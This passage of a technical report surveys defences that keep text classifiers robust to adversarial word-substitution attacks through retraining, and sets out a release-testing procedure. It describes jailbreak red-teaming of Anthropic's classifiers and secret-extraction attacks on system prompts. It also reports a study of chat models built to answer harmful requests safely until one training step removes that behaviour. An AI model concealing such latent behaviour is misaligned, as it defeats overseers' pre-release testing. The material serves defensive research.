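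The researchers tested BERT on IMDB film reviews with two word-substitution attacks. The genetic attack keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly combines and changes the most successful ones. PWWS chooses which words to replace by their importance, much as TextFooler does.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under the genetic attack | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93.1% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
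| Adversarial fine-tuning | 74.6% | 74.8% | 68.3% |
| Adversarial, with a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights | 76.6% | 73.9% | 69.1% |
| RIFT | 78.3% | 77.2% | 70.1% |

(One score under attack is slightly above the clean accuracy, probably because the researchers attacked only a sample of 1,000 reviews.)

RIFT improves on ordinary adversarial fine-tuning by two to four points in every column. Most of the robustness comes from the adversarial training itself, which makes the classifier less accurate on unaltered text. Even with RIFT, it gets about 22% of unaltered reviews wrong, compared with 7% after non-adversarial fine-tuning. Few operators would accept that error rate in a spam filter. Training took about ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

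The weights drifted steadily from their pretrained values during adversarial fine-tuning, and they drifted further when the researchers increased $\beta$ to emphasise robustness. Yet penalising this distance directly lowered accuracy by 0.9 points under one attack and raised it by 0.8 under the other. Distance alone is therefore a poor guide to how much useful information a model has lost.

RIFT preserves what the model learned in pretraining, and the researchers did not retrain their robust classifiers on new data. An operator could adapt it by freezing the January snapshot instead of the pretrained model, so that the June model has to keep the January model's features on attacked text. Angioni and colleagues' training method for image classifiers similarly uses the old model's scores, and Hossain and colleagues penalise changes in a guard model's hidden states. Both results were modest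 or hard to interpret, so the operator would need to test the adaptation separately.

### Smoothing a model across a sequence of tasks

Liu and colleagues designed their method, AdvCL, for repeated updates. It combines three additions to ordinary training:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{clean}}+0.1\,L_{\text{smooth}}+0.5\,L_{\text{clip}}+0.05\,L_{\text{align}}$$

The smoothing term is adversarial training on embeddings. For a quarter of each batch, the method moves the embeddings one step in the direction that raises the loss and trains on the perturbed embeddings. The clipping term penalises any text whose representation has a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the average representation of the current task's texts. For an eighth of each batch, the alignment term perturbs the embeddings to bring the text's representation closer to the previous task's average, then trains the model to predict the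 correct label. The method stores these averages but no old text.

The table shows results under attack for the six-task sequence. The first column of numbers is the average score over all tasks at the end of the sequence, and the second is the average drop on earlier tasks since the model learned them.

| Method | Final score under attack | Drop on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 37.47 | 7.52 |
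| EWC | 36.61 | 8.08 |
| Replay of 40 clean texts per task | 40.85 | 1.81 |
| Smoothing only | 43.23 | 1.68 |
| All three terms (AdvCL) | 44.22 | 0.40 |
| Smoothing and replay | 45.75 | 0.93 |

Smoothing accounts for about 85% of AdvCL's improvement in the final score. Clipping on its own lowered the score to 36.24. Adding a few stored texts to smoothing gave a higher final score than adding AdvCL's other two terms, although AdvCL had the smaller drop on earlier tasks. An operator who can keep old messages could therefore start with the simpler combination of smoothing and stored texts.

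AdvCL also raised the average clean score from 55.21 to 56.64. Liu and colleagues estimate that it requires 37.5% more computation. In their test with a different task order, scores under attack on earlier tasks rose by 0.24 points.

The results depend on the size of the disturbance in a way that is hard to explain. With smoothing only, clean scores on earlier tasks fell by 1.05 points at the default size of 0.10, 4.94 points at 0.15 and 0.05 points at 0.30. Liu and colleagues suggest that intermediate disturbances interfere with clean performance without smoothing the model consistently. Each task had only 200 test examples, so some of the variation could be noise. The benefit may be smaller against attacks that change words, since most of the attacks included in the average disturb embeddings instead.

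### Rewriting the input

When a defence is a separate model that processes text before it reaches the classifier, retraining the classifier does not change the defence's weights. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) introduces one such defence, ATINTER, a language model that reads each incoming text, tries to undo any adversarial changes, and passes the result to the classifier.

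Gupta and colleagues generated training data for the rewriter by running TextFooler against a BERT classifier of short film reviews. They saved every intermediate and final version of each attacked review and trained the rewriter to restore the original from any of them. They also included unaltered reviews, which the rewriter had to leave unchanged.

They then placed the same rewriter in front of three other classifiers without retraining anything. The attack success rates below are 100% minus the scores they report.

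| Classifier | Clean accuracy, without → with rewriter | TextFooler success rate, without → with rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.4% → 92.0% | 95.2% → 76.0% |
| RoBERTa | 94.1% → 93.7% | 95.0% → 74.9% |
| DistilBERT | 90.0% → 89.5% | 97.1% → 82.2% |
| ALBERT | 91.1% → 90.4% | 95.8% → 81.0% |

The rewriter helped RoBERTa slightly more than it helped BERT, even though replacing BERT with RoBERTa changes a classifier more than an ordinary update does. This is good evidence that the protection would survive retraining of the classifier, although about three quarters of the attacks still succeeded. Clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point in every case.

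The rewriter still depends on its training data. When Gupta and colleagues put the film-review rewriter in front of a news classifier, TextFooler's success rate fell from 81.8% to 69.2%. A rewriter trained on news cut it to 27.0%. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the film-review rewriter made almost no difference. A rewriter trained on January's spam could therefore become less useful as spammers change topics, even if the operator never changes it.

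The rewriter's effectiveness also depends on the kind of attack. On the film reviews, it barely affected BAE, an attack that uses a language model to choose replacement words. Increasing the rewriter's size from 220 million to 3 billion weights lowered the average success rate of five attacks from 70.6% to 54.1%. But even the smaller version took 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for a defence that retrains the classifier. An attacker could also target the rewriter itself, which Gupta and colleagues did not test.

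### Removing a dominant direction from the representation

Wang and colleagues' defence, PURE, adds a step with no trainable weights near the end of the classifier. A language model represents a text of $n$ tokens as a matrix $X$ with one row per token. PURE finds the direction $v_1$ along which the rows are largest overall, known as the first principal component, and subtracts it:

$$X\;\leftarrow\;X-(Xv_1)v_1^{\top}$$

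Common words tend to line up with this direction, and Wang and colleagues argue that attackers can exploit it because it is predictable. A second step, also without trainable weights, combines the remaining token vectors into one vector for the whole text. On short film reviews, PURE raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler attacks from 6.3% to 30.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 90.9%. Training took 1.2 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

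Removing the component explains little of this gain by itself. Accuracy under TextFooler was 10.3% with only that step and 16.1% with only the second step. Randomness also matters. PURE finds $v_1$ with a fast approximate method whose results vary slightly each time. When Wang and colleagues computed the direction exactly, accuracy under attack fell to 24.5% on the reviews, and from 17.2% to 3.9% on a paraphrase recognition task.

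TextFooler's search compares small differences in the classifier's scores, so random variation in those scores could mislead it without making the classifier much more robust. An attacker might recover much of the lost success by repeating each query and averaging the scores, but Wang and colleagues do not report testing this.

PURE is attractive for retraining because it needs no adversarial examples. If the benefit is real, the operator could fine-tune on clean June messages with the step in place and get a robust filter again. But the step works only if the classifier trains with it, so unlike the rewriter, it is not a separate layer of protection. The benefit also depends on the base model. On Qwen2.5, a newer kind of language model, removing one component raised accuracy under TextFooler only from 5.7% to 9.1%. Removing five raised it to 13.7% but cut clean accuracy from 93.5% to 87.6%.

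### Certified smoothing

A better attack could still defeat any of the methods so far. Certified smoothing gives a guarantee against every attack that makes up to a certain number of edits. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) does this by making many copies of a message, randomly deleting each token with probability $\psi$, classifying what is left of each copy, and returning the most common label.

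The guarantee follows from a short argument, given here for substitutions. Suppose a share $p$ of the copies come out as spam, and an attacker then replaces $r$ tokens. With probability $\psi^r$, the random deletions remove all $r$ replaced tokens, and the classifier sees exactly what it could have seen from the original message. The attacker can therefore change the result for at most a share $1-\psi^r$ of the copies. With two labels, the message still counts as spam whenever

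$$p-(1-\psi^r)>\tfrac12$$

If $\psi$ is 0.9 and 99% of copies are classified as spam, no six substitutions can change the label, since $0.9^6\approx0.53$. In practice, the operator estimates this share, $p$, from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty. Huang and colleagues prove bounds that also cover insertions and deletions.

The main improvement is to delete a larger share of the tokens in longer texts, which can lose more and still be recognisable. In tests with RoBERTa on four tasks, including spam detection, the average number of edits covered was more than 50% higher than with earlier methods that use a fixed deletion rate, and clean accuracy was no more than two points lower.

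Retraining can shrink the guarantee, although the mathematics still holds. If only 80% of the copies are classified as spam after an update, the same message is safe against three substitutions instead of six. Training on complete June messages could easily cause such a drop, because the classifier has to recognise spam from the few tokens left after deletion. The operator has to recompute the guarantee for every snapshot, for both old and new messages.

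Smoothing is also slow. Huang and colleagues classified 1,000 copies of each text to make a prediction and 4,000 more to certify it. A guarantee against a limited set of edits may also offer little protection against attacks outside that set. SAFER, an older certified method that swaps in random synonyms, raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler only from 6.3% to 7.6% in Wang and colleagues' tests.

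The number of edits is a rough measure of how much a text has changed. Inserting "not" can reverse a review's meaning with a single edit, and a harmless-looking paraphrase of a spam message may change more words than any certificate covers.

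## Checking a retrained classifier before release

A robustness measurement applies only to the version of the classifier that was attacked. An operator who measured 78% accuracy under attack on a spam filter in January doesn't know how robust the filter retrained in June is until someone attacks that version too. Clean accuracy and confidence, which operators routinely monitor, can't replace this test. Clean accuracy can rise while robustness disappears, as it did in Shafahi and colleagues' image classifiers, and a classifier can stay confident when it is wrong, as Sahoo and colleagues found when they perturbed embeddings.

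The most likely cause of lost robustness depends on the service. For a spam filter, it is frequent retraining on new mail that contains no adversarial examples. For content moderation, it is words changing meaning, and for a guard classifier that takes another model's activations as input, it is a change in that model.

### Leaving a robust classifier alone

Not retraining may also leave a classifier more vulnerable to attack, though the best evidence comes from detectors of malicious Android apps, not from text. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), which covers apps from 2008 to 2020, researchers trained seven kinds of classifier on one year's apps. They then attacked the classifiers on later years' apps by changing a few of the features that describe each app. Accuracy under attack tended to fall further as the gap between training and test years widened,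 with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.76.

They then retrained the classifiers on all the data up to a given year and tested them on later years. The loss in the table is the drop in accuracy under attack compared with accuracy under attack on unseen apps from the training period. Declared features are the permissions and similar items that an app lists, and behavioural features count the system calls it makes while running.

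| Features | Source of the data | Loss, one year's data → all past data | Accuracy under attack, one year's data → all past data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | Emulator | 10.5 → 3.6 points | 49.8% → 56.3% |
| Declared | Real phones | 9.6 → 1.4 points | 59.6% → 61.5% |
| Behavioural | Emulator | 18.0 → 22.7 points | 72.8% → 57.2% |
| Behavioural | Real phones | 16.9 → 18.7 points | 77.3% → 66.6% |

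Retraining reduced the accuracy loss for declared features but did not remove it, and it gave worse results for behavioural features. The improvement on real phones is also smaller than it looks, because most of it comes from a lower starting accuracy. Adding the loss back to the accuracy gives a starting point of 69.2% without retraining and 62.9% with it.

None of these classifiers had adversarial training. The researchers also designed the attack against a simpler model and altered lists of features rather than working apps. Their results show that robustness can fall as data ages, but not what happens to robustness gained from adversarial training.

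*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) adversarially trained seven kinds of Android malware detector, then followed them through three years of newer apps. Some detectors stayed fixed, while others trained every month on 400 new apps, chosen because the detector was unsure about them. The table gives averages over the three years.

| Initial training | Monthly updates | F1 on unaltered apps | Attack success rate |
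|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 26.7% | 99.9% |
| Ordinary | Clean apps | 49.8% | 98.2% |
| Adversarial | None | 29.5% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial | Clean apps | 47.9% | 19.4% |
| Adversarial | Clean and attacked apps | 49.0% | 0.6% |

Nobody appears to have run this experiment on text, but a similar one has been run on app detectors. Clean updates raised the attack success rate on hardened detectors from 0.1% to 19.4%, and adding attacked apps to the updates prevented nearly all of that rise without lowering F1. These success rates are probably too low, because the attacking program learned its strategy beforehand and did not adapt to the updated detectors. In a separate test that renewed the attack as the detectors hardened, it still succeeded 9.9% of the time.

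The hardened detectors that were not retrained kept their resistance to attack but became poor at ordinary detection, where their F1 had been about 75% in the first month. Attackers also find new methods while a detector stays unchanged. When McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors against half of the available edits, the attack succeeded 8.7% of the time using that half and 91.3% using the full set.

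### Different snapshots under one model name

An operator who rents a model may get a new snapshot without asking for one. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) put a secret key in the instructions of several OpenAI models and tried to extract it about 1,000 times per snapshot, using 16 kinds of attack. They obtained the key in 4.63% of attempts on one GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot and 16.11% on another, a difference of more than eight standard errors. The difference between two GPT-4 snapshots, 9.56% and 8.05%, could be due to chance.

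Evertz and colleagues studied secret extraction, which is a different task from fooling a classifier, but they also used GPT-4 models to label hateful tweets. One snapshot caught 82% of them and a later one caught 41%, apparently because the later one applied a stricter definition of hate. A classifier that catches 41% of unaltered hateful tweets, as the later snapshot did, will probably catch no more than that once attackers start rewording them.

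Compressing a model can matter as much as replacing it. In one packaged version of the open model CodeLlama 7B, storing the weights in 4 bits raised the attack success rate from 19.4% to 58.2%. In another package of the same model, doing so lowered the rate from 18.2% to 15.5%. An operator therefore has to test the exact file to be deployed and record its version, compression and threshold with the result. Researchers often omit such details. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 security papers and found that 53 did not identify their models precisely enough for others to repeat the work.

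### Why testing before the update is not enough

No black-box test of the January snapshot, meaning one that uses only inputs and outputs, can guarantee that it will stay robust after June's training. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that such tests can't provide this guarantee for any model, because two models can give identical outputs on every input and still respond differently to the same training step.

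A filter with two weights shows why. Suppose it multiplies a feature $x$ by one weight and then by another to get a spam score:

$$z=w_2w_1x$$

Two filters each give a message the score $w_1w_2x$. The first has $w_1=w_2=1$ and the second has $w_1=10$ and $w_2=0.1$, so both score every message as $x$. The operator then trains each filter for one step on the same legitimate message, with $x=1$. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the step subtracts, say, $0.02w_2$ from $w_1$ and $0.02w_1$ from $w_2$. In the first filter, both weights become 0.98 and the score drops slightly to $0.96x$. In the second, $w_1$ hardly changes but $w_2$ falls from 0.1 to −0.1, so the score becomes about $-x$ and the filter ranks messages in reverse order.

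Bakman and colleagues use the same freedom in larger networks to hide a chosen bad response that appears after one training step. They also trained chat models to behave well until they are updated. Their version of Llama 3.2 3B responded safely to 95.4% of a set of harmful requests before the update, and to 8.5% after one training step on 32 everyday instructions from Alpaca. The original model's rate went from 97.5% to 97.3%.

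The researchers made these models fragile on purpose, and they leave open whether ordinary training can produce such extreme fragility. An honest operator has no reason to expect a collapse after one step. But the argument about outputs applies to any network with more than one layer, and a trial update can miss the problem. When the single step used mathematics problems instead of everyday instructions, the fragile Llama model still responded safely to 92.3% of the requests. The operator therefore has to attack the snapshot that the real update produces.

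### A release test

Before retraining, the operator sets aside two sets of labelled messages, one from January and one from June, that will never enter the training data. If the two sets share copies of the same spam campaign with each other or with the training data, the test results will look better than they should. Experts should also recheck the old labels in case any words have changed meaning.

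After retraining, the operator uses harmless messages to set the new snapshot's threshold so that its false alarm rate matches the old one's. This rate can drift even when ROC-AUC is stable, as it did in Shire and Kim's tests. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a malware detector's ROC-AUC stayed above 99.8% for months after training, but a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Checking such a low rate takes many harmless messages. Even with 10,000, a true rate of 0.1% could easily produce between 4 and 17 false alarms.

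The operator runs the stored attacks next because each needs only one query. This is a regression test, and the operator can reject the new filter at once if it misses an attack that the old one had learned to catch. A pass is only weak evidence of robustness, so the operator then runs fresh attacks against both snapshots, on both sets of messages, with the same rules and budget. These should include character changes, word swaps and inserted text, with separate results for each, because a defence against one often fails against another.

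The operator also counts negative flips, the messages on which the attack failed before the update but succeeds after it. Some flips come from randomness in the attack. Running the attack twice on the old snapshot with different seeds gives a baseline for that noise.

The table shows invented results for the spam filter, with limits that the operator set before seeing them.

| Check | January snapshot | June candidate | Limit |
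|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, January messages | 95% | 96% | Fall of 1 point |
| Clean accuracy, June messages | 84% | 95% | No fall |
| Stored attacks caught | 97% | 96% | At least 95% |
| Accuracy under fresh attack, January messages | 78% | 70% | Fall of 4 points |
| Accuracy under fresh attack, June messages | 41% | 62% | No fall |
| Negative flips, January messages | – | 13% | 5% |

The candidate fails only two checks, the fresh attacks on January messages and the count of flips. Without those checks, the operator would have released it as an improvement. Rejecting it outright would also be a mistake, because spammers can choose which kind of spam to send, and the candidate's weakest score is 62%, while the January snapshot stops only 41% of attacked June spam. The sensible response is to retrain with attacked January messages mixed in and test again. If the filter is needed sooner,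 the operator could run both snapshots and block a message when either flags it, with stricter thresholds to limit false alarms.

A new snapshot can first run in shadow, scoring live messages without blocking any. The operator then moves traffic to it gradually and keeps the old snapshot ready for a rollback. A rollback has to restore the old threshold, base model and text processing along with the weights. An operator who rents the base model can do this only if the vendor still offers the old version. The rollback rule should be as definite as the limits in the table. For example, it could require a rollback if the false alarm rate is above 0.2% for a day or a new attack gets through more than half the time.

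### How many texts to attack

Small tests miss losses of this size. The standard formula for comparing two proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$ gives the number of texts needed for each snapshot:

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the given size, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. A fall from 78% to 70% then requires

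$$n=\frac{7.85\times(0.1716+0.2100)}{0.08^2}\approx 468$$

or about 470 attacked texts per version. With only 100 texts each, the operator would miss the fall about three times in four. Detecting a fall half as large, from 78% to 74%, takes nearly 1,800.

Testing both snapshots on the same messages reduces the number needed, because most messages give the same result twice and only the changes matter. In the table above, 13% of the January messages lost protection and 5% gained it. At those rates, a paired test such as McNemar's needs about 220 messages. The operator doesn't know the rates beforehand, so planning for 470 is safer.

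Making several comparisons increases the number of texts needed. If six comparisons at the 5% level (for example, three attacks on two sets of messages) are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in four. Dividing the 5% among the six lowers that chance but raises the requirement to about 720 texts. The test also needs more texts if some are near-copies from one spam campaign, because these provide less information than the same number of unrelated messages.

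A retrained classifier may have lost robustness even if the test detects no fall. Suppose the candidate scores 75% on 470 texts and the old snapshot scored 78%. If the two samples are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 8. An operator who wants to rule out an 8-point loss should release the filter only if every loss in the interval is smaller than 8 points, which usually takes a larger sample.

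How long the check takes depends mainly on the attack. At the query counts in Lan and colleagues' tests, attacking 470 texts on two snapshots would take about 310,000 queries with TextFooler and 5.5 million with Charmer. At 100 queries a second, that is under an hour for TextFooler and about 15 hours for Charmer. Testing on both January and June messages doubles these figures, though the operator can reuse the old snapshot's January results if the attack hasn't changed. It makes sense to run TextFooler first, and Charmer only if the candidate withstands it. Attacks by people cost far more than automated ones.

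### What operators publish

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on fresh attacks. It describes Anthropic's tests of successive classifier systems that guard its Claude models against requests for help with weapons, such as chemical and biological ones. People looked for jailbreaks against each new system, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

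| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier reading prompt and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The final system was tested with about 1,700 hours of attacks and had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities found, but the counts are too small to distinguish it reliably from the others. If it were as vulnerable as the two-classifier system, there would be a 48% chance that attackers would find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If it were as vulnerable as the previous generation, the chance would be 12%. The protected models and attackers' rewards also changed between some tests.

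Other parts of Anthropic's procedure match the release test above. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds using ordinary conversations and kept about 7,000 stored exchanges from attackers whose work was never used in training. They also ran the final system in shadow mode for a month, during which it flagged 0.05% of traffic. However, they compared redesigned systems and do not report how robustness changes when Anthropic retrains one design on new data.

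The fullest account of routine updates comes from the gaming platform Roblox (2025). It retrains a classifier that detects attempts to share or ask for personal information, and adds new evasion tricks to the training data as they appear. Moderators and language models also attack the classifier during development. Roblox compares versions by running the same attack tool against each one and measuring how often messages get past it. This is close to running a fresh attack on every snapshot, but Roblox doesn't publish the rates. It also adds successful attacks to the training data, so those attacks can then serve only as a regression test.

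An earlier post by Roblox (2025) describes separate training and evaluation data and a "golden set" of examples picked by policy experts. It gives no threshold that a new version must meet and no rule for rolling one back.

The first version of Roblox's personal information classifier had an F1 score of 94% on the company's own test data in 2025. When Roblox described the second version, it reported scores of 63% for the first and 91% for the second on a refreshed test set. The first version's drop from 94% to 63% may partly reflect new ways of evading the filter. But the test set also changed, and the first version received only one speaker's messages, while the second received the whole conversation. Roblox has also released a benchmark of artificial chats, which outsiders can use to test every version on the same attacks. ROOST, a group that shares online safety tools, says the chats use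 known evasion techniques.

Outside checks are useful because an operator's own tests cover only the tricks it has thought of. Help Net Security's *Roblox chat moderation gets bypassed by leet speak and code words* describes an audit in which altered spellings and code words got past the platform's moderation.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) says the company updates its moderation training data with real traffic, expert labels and synthetic examples. The performance scores date from the model's release in September 2024 and cover only unaltered text, with no figure for accuracy under attack. OpenAI's developer guide warns that the company plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, so customers who set their own thresholds may have to adjust them. They would also need to repeat their robustness tests.

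Wikimedia Phabricator's *Provide a recommendation on the optimal retraining frequency for ML models* (2025) recommends at least yearly retraining for a model that predicts which edits Wikipedia editors will undo, because its precision falls by about 1% a year. That schedule is based on performance on ordinary edits, and robustness to deliberate evasion could decline faster or slower.

No large email provider appears to have published a comparable account for its spam filter in 2025 or 2026. Operators also do not appear to have released accuracy under fresh attack for the same classifier before and after a routine update. Those figures would show how much robustness a deployed classifier loses when it is retrained.
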